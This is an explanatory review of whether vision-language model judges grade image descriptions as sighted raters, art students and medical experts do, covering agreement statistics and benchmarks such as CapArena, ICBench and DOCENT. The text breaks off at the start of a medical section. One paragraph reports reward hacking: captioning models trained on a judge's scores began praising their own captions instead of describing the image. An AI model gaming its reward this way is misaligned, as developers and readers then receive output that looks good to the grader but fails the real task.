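# Do vision-language models grade image descriptions as human experts do?

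## Image descriptions, model judges and measures of agreement

An image description is a written account of what an image shows, from a one-line caption to several paragraphs. The counterpart for film and video is audio description, a narration of what happens on screen. Blind people rely on image descriptions, search systems index them, and developers train AI models on hundreds of millions of them. People used to grade these descriptions, but much of the grading is now done by vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text as input and produce text. A VLM judge is a VLM prompted or trained to score or compare descriptions. How closely do the scores of VLM judges agree with those of ordinary sighted raters, experts in the subject of the image, and blind and low-vision (BLV) readers?

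Developers already use these scores. To rank models, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, built an automatic test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, compares a new model's descriptions of 600 photographs with those of three baseline models. Each run costs about $4. To filter training data, the Douyin SAIL Team and LV-NUS Lab (2025), in *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report*, used small judges to cut a collection of 300 million captions to 250 million. *Trust the Model* (2025) describes a compact judge for the same purpose, trained on 1-to-10 scores from Google's Gemini. The Douyin judges also learned from a larger model's scores, so their reported precision and recall of about 90% or better seem to measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The newest use is rating accessibility text. In *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026), 19 VLMs rated audio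 descriptions on the same six dimensions as human raters. Judge scores can also serve as a training signal. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, rewarded captioning models for output that a judge scored highly, which can train the models to reproduce the judge's errors.

### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement the judge receives the image, an instruction and the description, and returns a number. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, write this as a function of an image, a question and a candidate answer, whose output is a score from 1 to K together with the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. With K = 5, a prompt might read:

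> Look at the photograph and read the description below it. Rate the description from 1 to 5. Give 5 if everything in it is true of the photograph and nothing important is missing. Give 3 if the main content is right but details are wrong or missing. Give 1 if it would mislead a reader about the photograph. Reply with the number only.

If the judge puts most of its probability on 4 and some on 5, a developer can use the more likely digit or average the digits weighted by their probabilities, which gives a fractional score such as 4.3.

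A model judge's scores depend a good deal on how the prompt words the levels of the scale, as human raters' scores did before. Narins, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Validated Image Caption Rating Dataset*, blamed vague scales for the poor consistency of earlier collections. They wrote out five levels, from captions that misidentify the objects up to captions that also place things in space and interpret the setting or event, and trained their raters on them. Agreement between raters was 12% to 19% higher than in an older collection, depending on the statistic, but their captions averaged only 11 words. Cheng and colleagues tried 1-to-5 scores on long descriptions and gave up because most of the texts covered the main content of the image, annotators could not settle on a precise grade, and their scores did not match.

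A single overall score is also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained small captioning models on 0-to-10 scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 judge that was also given a reference caption for comparison. The captioning models began praising their own captions instead of describing the image, and one of them won only 7.8% of comparisons against the same model before this training.

Instead of grading each description, a judge can compare two. It receives the image and both texts and chooses the first, the second or a tie, the three answers allowed by the GPT-4o prompt in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025). Thousands of such verdicts can be combined to rank the models that wrote the descriptions. Cheng and colleagues did this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at 1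 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)). The strengths are chosen to best fit the recorded verdicts. Pairwise comparison doesn't measure absolute quality, however, so the better of two descriptions may still be unfit for use.

A rubric breaks the judgement into small true-or-false checks. In RubiCap, one check for a photograph of a cake is whether the caption mentions the inscription on it. Each check has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for minor, important and critical failings, and the score is the weight of the passed checks divided by the total weight. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, object to averages of this kind because a description with one fatal error can still score well by passing many trivial checks. They separate essential facts, about four per image, from finer details, about six. A description that fails any essential check scores zero, and otherwise its score is the share of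 finer checks it passes. With four essential checks and six finer ones, a description that misses only one finer detail scores 5/6, or 0.83, while one that misses only one essential fact scores 0. A plain average would give both 0.9.

In these two systems, a language model without access to the image applies the rubric. The first uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the second uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (2025). A stronger VLM with access to the image wrote the checks beforehand. Agreement with people then depends mostly on whether the list contains the right checks, because a text-only judge cannot detect a mistaken one.

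Any of the three formats can work with or without a reference, which is a description of the same image written by a person. Without one, the judge must rely on its own reading of the image. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, give two reasons for using a reference. First, there is no single correct way to describe an image, and an expert's text shows what the task requires. Second, a judge that shares components with the model under test may miss the same errors. However, Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, found that scores based on similarity to references correlate more strongly with sighted people's ratings than with those of blind and low-vision people. They examined conventional metrics, not VLM judges, but a judge that relies heavily on a reference could have the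 same problem.

### Why older metrics gave way

Automatic grading is older than VLM judges. BLEU (2002) counts the short word sequences that a text shares with human references, and CIDEr (2015) rewards wording on which several references agree. CLIPScore (2021) needs no reference. It measures how closely an image and a text match in the internal representation of CLIP, a model that learned to pair images with captions. These metrics suited captions of about ten words, the average in MSCOCO, the collection on which captioning research long relied. A long description can be correctly worded in many ways, so counting shared phrases works poorly, and CLIPScore can cut off long texts because CLIP accepts only a limited length. Ananthram and colleagues observe that the older metrics target mistakes such as naming the wrong object, which have become uncommon, while long descriptions get wrong who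 is doing what. In their example, a picture of three figures, BLEU and CIDEr both gave the higher score to a description in which the wrong man pours the water. Cheng and colleagues compared rankings of models that write detailed descriptions. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), the correlation with the human ranking was −0.28 for CIDEr, −0.57 for CLIPScore and 0.93 for GPT-4o as judge.

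### Factuality, informativeness and usefulness

Factuality is whether the description is true of the image. Informativeness is how much of the image's relevant content it conveys. A description can be factual without being very informative. Cheng and colleagues describe a mural of a spiritual figure that one model called a mural of a woman, which is accurate but omits the main fact, that the woman is a spiritual figure. Usefulness is how well the description serves a given reader's purpose, so it varies by reader. A pedestrian and an art student, for example, need different things from a description of the same street scene.

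Researchers name these qualities differently and define them differently. Cheng and colleagues use the terms precision and informativeness, while Ananthram and colleagues count mistakes and omissions. In *ITIScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) had people rate long captions for completeness and for "relevance", which covers both describing the main content and leaving out what does not belong. Narins and colleagues combine accuracy and completeness in a single five-level scale. Two studies that report agreement on "quality" may therefore have measured different things.

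A rater who cannot see the image can judge usefulness, but not factuality or informativeness. Checking factuality requires the image or a trustworthy substitute, such as an expert's reference; without either, a reader can catch little more than contradictions within the text. Judging informativeness also requires the image, because nobody can notice an omission without knowing what was there. A blind reader can report whether the text answered the question, came in a workable order, or was too long to follow while walking. But that reader has to assume the description is true, so a fluent, false description can earn a high mark for usefulness.

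Sighted raters have the opposite limitation. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first asked six blind and low-vision participants to rate navigation descriptions for qualities that included fear and actionability (whether a person could act on the text). They used 25 sighted annotators for the large-scale ratings, but argued that these annotators could not authentically judge a blind person's experience. They therefore replaced actionability with the accuracy of directions and distances, and fear with checks for hazards and invented content. This made the ratings feasible, but it meant that part of the usefulness rating now measured factual accuracy. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Sightation Counts* that raters and readers often differ in their needs and visual abilities.

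### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same answer. For scores on a scale, researchers often also report the share of items on which the two scores are within one point of each other. Both figures are easy to understand but can be misleadingly high. If human raters mark 90 of 100 descriptions as correct and 10 as containing an error, a judge that marks every description as correct agrees with them on 90 descriptions but misses all 10 with errors.

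Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the example, the human answers "correct" with frequency 0.9 and the judge with frequency 1, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. Suppose a second judge finds six of the ten faulty descriptions and wrongly flags four of the good ones. Its agreement is only two points higher, at 92%, but p_e falls to 0.82 and kappa rises to 0.56. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For scores on a scale, weighted versions of kappa count near misses as partial agreement.

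Percentage agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of text. On one popular benchmark, percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every model, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa near 0.48. The correction for chance probably does not explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 when two answers are equally common. The two measures also seem to treat ties differently. The percentage leaves out pairs that people had called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

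Kappa has a weakness when nearly all items deserve the same label, because it can then be low even if raters mostly agree. This problem is common in research on image descriptions, since published descriptions are mostly correct. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, two sets of ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11 because almost every rating was the same, which made the agreement expected by chance very high. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) treats kappa as more reliable than raw agreement when one label is rare, since it penalises a judge that always gives the common label. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa can fall toward zero even for a judge that does well on the rare label, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the correct labels are known. Reporting kappa with the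 raw agreement and the frequency of each label addresses most of both concerns.

Rank correlations measure only how similarly the judge and the human order the descriptions. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of descriptions that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. If the judge's order for five descriptions matches the human's except that the top two are swapped, Spearman's coefficient is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8, because nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed. Human scores from 1 to 5 contain many ties, which two variants of Kendall's coefficient, tau-b and tau-c, adjust for.

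Mean absolute error is the average gap between the judge's score and the human's, in points on the scale. The following scores show that this measure of distance can give very different results from measures of order.

| Description | Human score | Judge score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| B | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

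The judge and the human rank the five descriptions in the same order, so both rank correlations equal 1. The judge's errors add up to 6.8, a mean of 1.36 points on a scale four points wide. This judge would do well at picking the best of the five but would be worthless as a filter. The Douyin team discarded captions that scored below 3, and under that rule all five would survive, including one that the human gave the lowest possible mark. The judge lacks calibration, so its 4 does not mean the same as a human's 4. A low error does not guarantee a good judge either. A judge that gave every description a 3 would have a mean error of 1.2, lower than that of the judge in the table, without telling any two descriptions apart.

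The order in which real judges place also depends on the measure. On a benchmark of 5,717 answers about images, Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with human scores and a mean error of 1.12, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B had a correlation of 0.29 and a mean error of 1.01. Gemini's ranking of the answers was closer to the human ranking, but its scores were further from the human scores on average. Judges in general tend to be better at ranking answers than at scoring them.

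The unit of comparison matters as much as the formula. Description-level agreement concerns individual descriptions or pairs of them, while system-level agreement concerns the ranking of the models that wrote them. System-level agreement is usually higher because random errors on single descriptions cancel out over hundreds of images, but it can rest on very few data points. Wei and colleagues report a perfect Spearman correlation of 1.000 between their benchmark and a public leaderboard of human preferences, but they compare only five models, and a random ordering of five models has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the leaderboard exactly.

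### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another about descriptions, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with the human ceiling, the level at which human raters agree among themselves, rather than with 100%. In CapArena, two annotators picked the same answer in 68.3% of pairs, and GPT-4o matched the human annotator in 62.8%. A simple rule that ignores the image can serve as a floor. Choosing the longer description matched the human choice in 58.5% of pairs, about ten points below the human ceiling. GPT-4o's agreement was a little under halfway from that floor to the ceiling.

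The ceiling set by human agreement depends on which pairs are sampled. Cheng and colleagues also report 78.2% agreement on 400 pairs drawn at random during annotation; the 68.3% comes from equal numbers of pairs at four levels of difficulty, with ties counted. Annotators agreed on 81% of the easiest pairs, which compared a strong model with a weak one, and on 62% of the hardest. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to differing views of which parts of an image deserve emphasis, which further training of the annotators would not remove.

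The ceiling set by human agreement also depends on the number of raters. Xu and colleagues averaged 15 ratings for each caption, which gives a much steadier score than one person's rating. A judge can therefore agree with the average more closely than two individuals agree with each other, without being better than a careful panel. The benchmark on which Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini and Phi-4 has only one human score per answer, so nobody can compute a ceiling from it. A one-point discrepancy may be the judge's error or the annotator's.

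## Agreement with ordinary sighted raters on caption benchmarks

Much of the evidence on VLM judges comes from descriptions of everyday photographs, which sighted people can rate without special training. CapArena measures both description-level and system-level agreement using the same votes.

### The votes in CapArena

Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 votes between October 2024 and February 2025. The photographs came from DOCCI, which pairs each picture with a long human description, and these descriptions were ranked alongside those of 14 models. Annotators saw a photograph and two anonymous descriptions, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The guidelines told them to penalise invented objects heavily, not to reward length for its own sake, and to imagine a visually impaired person asking what the picture shows. Votes took 142 seconds on average, and the platform discarded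 any made in under five seconds. It also favoured the pairings that would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking, so models of similar strength were compared more often.

More than ten graduate students in natural language processing cast the votes, including the paper's first four authors. They were sighted and familiar with captioning research, so they had more practice than crowd workers but no first-hand knowledge of what a blind reader needs. Their votes ranked GPT-4o first and the human writers second, though the human descriptions won about half of their 83 direct comparisons with GPT-4o's.

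Cheng and colleagues then had automatic graders judge the same comparisons. Each VLM judge received the photograph, both descriptions and nearly the same guidelines as the annotators, and could also declare a tie. For metrics that produce a score, the description with the higher score won, and a small gap counted as a tie. To rank the models by each grader, they replaced every human vote with the grader's choice and recalculated the ratings.

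| Grader | Matches human vote, all pairs | Easiest pairs | Hardest pairs | Rank correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.5% | 73.9% | 55.2% | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.6% | 70.9% | 53.7% | 0.92 |
| Longer description wins | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.79 |
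| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 68.7% | 46.0% | 0.89 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | 35.5% | −0.57 |

The VLM judges, all from 2024 or early 2025, have similar scores, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL does almost as well as GPT-4o. Showing GPT-4o the human reference description left its agreement on single pairs at 62.7% and raised the rank correlation only to 0.94. All the judges fall short of the human annotators, most clearly where the two writers are well matched. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures come from 100 pairs at each level of difficulty, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way on the hardest pairs.

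### Why a metric can match votes and still misrank models

METEOR, a 2005 metric that counts matching words and synonyms, agrees with the human voter on single pairs more often than VDC-Score does. VDC-Score is a newer method that turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the answers against the description. But VDC-Score ranks the models much better (0.89 against 0.79). Always picking the longer description agrees with the voter on single pairs more often than either metric, but ranks the models worse than both.

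A grader's ranking of models depends on the direction of its errors as well as their number. Suppose people prefer model A's description to model B's in 55 of 100 pairs. One grader disagrees with people on 40 of the 100 pairs, but at random, so it reverses 22 of A's wins and 18 of B's. A then has 33 + 18 = 51 wins and still ranks first. Over enough comparisons, random errors like these narrow the gap between two models without reversing it. A second grader disagrees with people on only 30 pairs, but always in B's favour. A then has 25 wins and B ranks first, even though this grader agrees with people more often than the first one does (70% of pairs against 60%).

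The length rule makes errors of this kind. In the automatic version of CapArena, GPT-4o's descriptions average 116 words and LLaVA-1.6-34B's average 125, so the rule tends to prefer LLaVA, which the human voters placed second from last. Model judges can favour length too, but GPT-4o's errors were more evenly spread. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues compared each model's share of wins under a grader with its share under human votes. The average gap was 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR. They conclude that GPT-4o's disagreements with people are mostly random and do little damage to the ranking. By contrast, CLIPScore does worst on the easiest pairs, which match a strong model against a weak one, so it must often prefer the weak one.

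A rank correlation of 0.94 still allows mistakes among the top models, the ones developers care about most. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks first on the automatic test but fourth of the 14 models in the human votes. Only 41 rating points separated it from GPT-4o in the human ranking, a gap that on the usual Elo scale means the stronger model wins about 56% of comparisons. Much of the high correlation comes from telling good models from poor ones, so it is weak evidence that a judge can tell which of two leading models describes images better.

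### Prompted judges and trained metrics in 2026

Xu and colleagues tested newer judges on newer descriptions. For their ICBench collection, ten models wrote 20,400 short and 20,400 long captions of 2,040 images from free photography websites, and 30 trained annotators gave about 1.8 million ratings. The judges included two of those ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and several open models with around 8 billion parameters.

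The team compared them with its own metric, ITIScore. An image generator draws a new picture from the caption. A VLM then takes in both pictures and the caption, and a small trained component converts the VLM's internal representation into scores. If the caption leaves out a dog that is in the original picture, the new picture will probably have no dog either, and the difference between the pictures reveals the omission. The team trained the component on human ratings in ICBench and tested it on held-out captions.

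The following values of Kendall's tau-b, all from Xu and colleagues, set a prompted judge against this trained metric and the older CLIPScore.

| Human ratings | CLIPScore | GPT-5, prompted | ITIScore, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (2015), short captions | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ICBench, short captions, relevance | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| ICBench, long captions, relevance | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
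| ICBench, long captions, completeness | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| LongCap-Arena (2025), long captions, descriptiveness | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.46 means that GPT-5 and the averaged raters put about 73 of every 100 pairs of captions in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the raters about as well. Newer models have made modest gains in judging content. On LongCap-Arena, GPT-5 reached 0.50 for descriptiveness and 0.43 for relevance, compared with 0.49 and 0.37 for GPT-4o. Model size also made little difference. Averaged over all the qualities rated in ICBench, the open 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL reached 0.44 and GPT-5 reached 0.47.

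Training on human ratings improved agreement more than using a larger judge did. With ordinary prompting, the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL3.5 had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of completeness for long captions. Adding the redrawn picture without training raised this to 0.45, training on human ratings without the picture raised it to 0.56, and doing both raised it to 0.62. However, part of that gain probably comes from learning how one panel of raters used its scale. ITIScore's lead over GPT-5 is about 0.16 on ICBench's long captions but only 0.04 to 0.06 on Composite and LongCap-Arena, whose ratings were not used to train it.

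GPT-5's ratings agree with human ones more closely when ranking whole models than when comparing single captions, and the contrast is as strong as in CapArena. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-5's scores for each of the ten caption writers, the resulting rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.93, depending on the quality rated. But GPT-5 orders roughly one pair of captions in four differently from the human panel.

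Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *RIGEL*, reached a similar result with a model of only 2 billion parameters. They argue that a language model is poorly suited to giving marks because it spreads its predictions over about 100,000 word fragments when only the digits 1 to 5 matter. They replaced this output with a small component that predicts only the five marks, then trained the model further on human ratings. On Flickr8K-Expert, an older collection of short captions, RIGEL had a tau-b of 0.60 without a reference, against 0.62 for G-VEval, a method that prompts GPT-4o. On Flickr8K-CF, which has similar captions, RIGEL was slightly ahead (0.40 against 0.39). As with ITIScore, most of the agreement came from training on human ratings. On Flickr8K-Expert, the new component reached only 0.22 without this training, while even the ordinary output reached 0.59 with it.

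Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) tested an even smaller metric, BEiTScore. Its larger version has 675 million parameters, a twentieth of the size of FLEUR, a 2024 method that prompts the open model LLaVA for a score. They used six human-rated collections: Composite, the two Flickr8K sets, Polaris, Nebula and the caption ratings of Narins and colleagues. BEiTScore beat FLEUR on five, for example by 0.63 to 0.58 on Polaris (Kendall's tau-c), and lost narrowly on Composite. These results show that a small trained metric can beat an older prompted model, but they don't show whether it can beat a current one, because the tests included no large commercial judge.

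### Short captions as a test

All three teams complain that the usual benchmarks are too easy or too narrow. Of the seven earlier datasets that Xu and colleagues list, only LongCap-Arena has long captions, and four record a single score for how well the caption fits the image. *VELA* (2025) introduced LongCap-Arena, which contains 32,246 judgements of long captions from 1,020 annotators. On LongCap-Arena too, a trained metric outperformed prompted language models.

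Gomes and colleagues provide direct evidence that the human-rated short-caption sets barely measure the ability to detect altered details, which matters a great deal for long descriptions. They trained BEiTScore in two stages, first to tell correct captions from altered ones, many of them long, and then on human ratings. Skipping the first stage hardly changed the results on the six human-rated sets, where the larger version lost between 0 and 0.024. On a new test with long captions and altered details, skipping it lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 76%. GPT-4o scored 77% on the same test.

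CLIPScore almost equals GPT-5 on the short captions of Composite but falls far behind on the short captions of ICBench, so length alone does not explain where CLIPScore fails. The captions in Composite date from 2015 and often name wrong objects, which CLIPScore can detect, while recent models make subtler mistakes at any length. A high correlation on an old collection is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will grade current captions.

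### A narrower question

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (2025) a much narrower task than rating overall quality, which requires each rater to decide how much an omission counts against a mistake. Five models each described 209 puzzles before solving them. The puzzles showed real-world objects in panels, with several answer options. GPT-5.2 received each puzzle, a reference description that people had checked, and the model's description. It had to answer yes if the description correctly identified the objects, the layout of the panels and the answer options, and no if objects were misidentified, invented or missing. It was told to allow small omissions and to ignore whether the description would help anybody solve the puzzle. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 92.8% of the 1,045 descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86.

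This percentage isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 62.8% in CapArena, where a tie was a third possible answer, but there are good reasons to expect more agreement on narrow questions. Differences over emphasis, to which Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between their annotators, matter much less. Two people who disagree about whether the dog or the background deserves more space can still agree that the second panel shows a dog. A slight difference in taste can also reverse a preference between two almost equally good descriptions, but it changes a yes-or-no verdict only when the description is close to the threshold. In VRIQ the checked reference also helped the judge by listing what the description should contain.

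The mix of descriptions also raised the figure. GPT-5.2 accepted only 12% of the descriptions by LLaVA-1.6, an early open model, and agreed with people on 97.1% of them. For the other four models, agreement ranged from 89.0% to 93.8%. When most descriptions are good, these percentages overstate the judge's skill because much of the agreement could occur by chance. GPT-5.2 rejected 16 of GPT-4o's 209 descriptions and disagreed with the human labels on 16 of the 209. If people also rejected 16, they and GPT-5.2 rejected only eight of the same descriptions, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.46 for GPT-4o's descriptions alone.

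Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked GPT-5.2, which had also drafted the reference descriptions, by giving the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). The two models agreed on 97.4% of the labels, so GPT-5.2 agreed with another model more often than with people. Models from different companies can share the same mistakes, so agreement between them cannot replace human labels.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) allows a comparison of broad and narrow questions within one study, although it concerns generated images rather than descriptions. An automatic scorer and human reviewers had a kappa of 0.65 on whether an image showed a given value orientation at all. The best of three VLM judges, a Gemini model, had a kappa of only 0.30 with the human majority on which of two images showed it more strongly, and the annotators agreed no better with one another. Most of the disagreement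 came from ties. The human majority called the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of the judges did so in 5. In the other 30 pairs, the judges chose the same image as the human majority 22 times.

Narrow questions produce more agreement but less information. GPT-5.2 gave the same yes to 193 of GPT-4o's descriptions, so its verdicts cannot rank them or show which would be most useful to a reader. One remedy is to ask many narrow questions about each description. In *VCap* (2026), a VLM compares five models' captions of the same image and lists the facts each omits or gets wrong, and human annotators confirm or reject every item. The counts allow a finer comparison than a single yes or no. But the annotators review only the items the VLM lists, so they do not catch errors it overlooks.

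### What lay ratings and averages leave out

The human raters in these studies often disagree with each other. Koyama and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and report 0.45 for the video captions they collected and 0.37 and 0.44 for two collections of image captions. Averaging many ratings helps, as in ICBench, but Xu and colleagues also rescaled each person's ratings by that person's mean and spread before averaging. This removes differences between strict and lenient raters, but it also removes the original meaning of the ratings, so the resulting scores can be used to test a judge's ordering of captions but not its calibration.

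A correlation across thousands of captions also doesn't show which ones the judge gets wrong. Koyama and colleagues describe a caption that misread the word "crepes" on a sign as "cremes" and left out the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave it 0.42, while RIGEL gave it 0.78 and both G-VEval and FLEUR gave it 0.83. Judges can also score captions too low. People gave full marks to a caption about a man on a dirt bike, but G-VEval and FLEUR gave it less than 0.6. A developer who knew only the average correlation wouldn't know that misread signs might be a weak point, or how far off any one score could be. Researchers have computed uncertainty intervals for captions from Polaris, but these address only the size of the possible error.

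Agreement scores don't reveal errors that the lay rater and the judge both miss. If a description misnames a painting technique and neither notices, the benchmark counts their matching verdicts as a success for the judge. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their photographs show mostly everyday life, with no artworks or medical images. Detecting such errors requires raters who know the subject, such as the experts who rated descriptions of art for PoSh.

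## Agreement with domain experts in art and medicine

For art, the main evidence on agreement with informed raters comes from DOCENT, a collection of rated descriptions. Ananthram and colleagues presented it at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference together with PoSh, an automatic metric for long descriptions.

### Art students' ratings in DOCENT

DOCENT contains 1,750 artworks from the US National Gallery of Art, mostly paintings, with some sketches, prints and sculptures. Each has a reference description that an expert wrote for accessibility. These descriptions average 251 words, about twice the length of the human descriptions in CapArena, and cover details such as clothing, posture and gaze.

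For 100 of the works, Ananthram and colleagues collected descriptions from four 2024 models: LLaVA-1.6-7B, Molmo-D-7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They hired 24 art history students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, who saw the artwork, the reference and the models' descriptions. Half of the students made 300 fine-grained judgments, which took about 18 minutes each. They highlighted the words that were wrong in a model's description, then the words in the reference that covered what the description left out. The other half made 600 overall judgments, which took about five minutes each. They compared two descriptions of the same work for mistakes, omissions and overall quality, choosing "much better", "slightly better" or "equal" for each.

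The students marked only about 5% of the words in GPT-4o's and Claude's descriptions as mistakes. Omissions were far more common, and even GPT-4o's descriptions conveyed no more than about half of the references' content.

These ratings depend less on knowledge of art than one might expect. The prompt told the models to describe only what is visible, without interpretation, so they had little reason to name a style or technique or explain a symbol. The task mostly required looking patiently at the art. The raters were also students rather than senior experts. One art historian with a doctorate, who writes accessibility descriptions for a museum, repeated 20 of the fine-grained judgments and 30 of the overall ones, and marked fewer faults than the students did. The students had marked 93% of the omissions the expert found, but only 65% of the mistakes.

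### How PoSh grades a description

PoSh compares a description with the reference and doesn't use the image. It first converts each text into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A parser does this sentence by sentence, and a second program merges mentions of the same object, such as "a man" and a later "he". For example, the reference "A brown hawk holds a green fish" has five components: the hawk, the fish, the two colours and the holding. If the model wrote "A white hawk holds a fish", its description has four.

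PoSh then turns each component into a question about the other text, such as whether the reference mentions a hawk or whether that hawk is white. Qwen3-14B, an open language model from 2025, answers each question on a scale from 1 to 5. If a text mentions several women, the question needs a label such as "the woman in white", so PoSh tries several labels and keeps the simplest one that Qwen3 can find in the other text. Because each attribute stays attached to its object, a description that puts the white robe on the wrong person fails the check even if it contains all the right words.

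Finally, PoSh averages the answers. The score for mistakes falls when the description includes something the reference does not support, and the score for omissions falls when the description leaves out something in the reference. If every answer were yes or no, the hawk description would score 3/4 for mistakes, because only "white" fails, and 3/5 for omissions, because "brown" and "green" are missing. The wrong colour counts twice, although the students were told to count such an error only as a mistake. PoSh can also penalise a true detail if the reference does not mention it.

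### Agreement with the art students

Ananthram and colleagues tested PoSh and other graders by having each one score descriptions separately. They then correlated the difference between two descriptions' scores with the students' choice between them. The values in the table are Spearman correlations. The graders include SPICE, a 2016 metric that also uses scene graphs, and LLaVA-Critic, an open 72-billion-parameter VLM trained as a judge.

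| Grader | Input besides the description | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | none | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| CIDEr | reference | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| CLIPScore | image | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SPICE | reference | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| LLaVA-Critic | image and reference | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | image and reference | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | image | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
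| GPT-5 | image and reference | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PoSh | reference | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

PoSh's scores match the students' judgments more closely than GPT-4o's do on all three questions, and much more closely than those of CIDEr or CLIPScore. GPT-5 (2025) does as well as PoSh on overall quality and better on mistakes. It doesn't need an expert reference to do this, since adding one to the image raised its correlations by only 0.01 to 0.03. PoSh is clearly better on omissions. Part of this lead probably comes from the study's design, because the students judged omissions against the same reference that PoSh checks item by item. But GPT-5 did worse on omissions even with the reference, so checking each item seems to help too.

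Graders that do well on everyday photographs may not do well on art. LLaVA-Critic agreed with CapArena's voters more often than any other grader that Ananthram and colleagues tested, but it trails GPT-5 and PoSh in judging the overall quality of DOCENT's art descriptions. Choosing the longer description works fairly well in CapArena but does worse than chance in DOCENT.

The best graders may already match the students' judgments of overall quality about as closely as a human expert does. On the 30 pairs that the museum expert also judged, the expert's choices correlated with the students' at 0.49 for overall quality, 0.50 for omissions and 0.73 for mistakes, using Pearson correlations, which compare the ratings themselves instead of their ranks. The figure for mistakes is higher than GPT-5's 0.60, but with only 30 pairs the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.86.

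PoSh is much weaker at showing where the errors are. Ananthram and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms. PoSh scored 0.58 for mistakes and 0.68 for omissions, compared with 0.50 for random guessing on both. The team also used PoSh scores to train a captioning model, and graduate students in language processing compared its descriptions with those of a model trained to imitate the references. On 40 pairs, the PoSh-trained model left out less but made more mistakes. It had a small advantage in overall quality, but the raters agreed too poorly on quality for this to mean much.

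### Medical graders that see the image

In medicine, most research concerns radiology reports, in which a radiologist describes an X-ray or scan and answers the question that prompted it. AI models now draft such reports, and researchers have built many automatic graders for the drafts. But most of these graders are language models that compare the draft with a radiologist's report, without access to the image. Few studies test a VLM judge in the sense used here.

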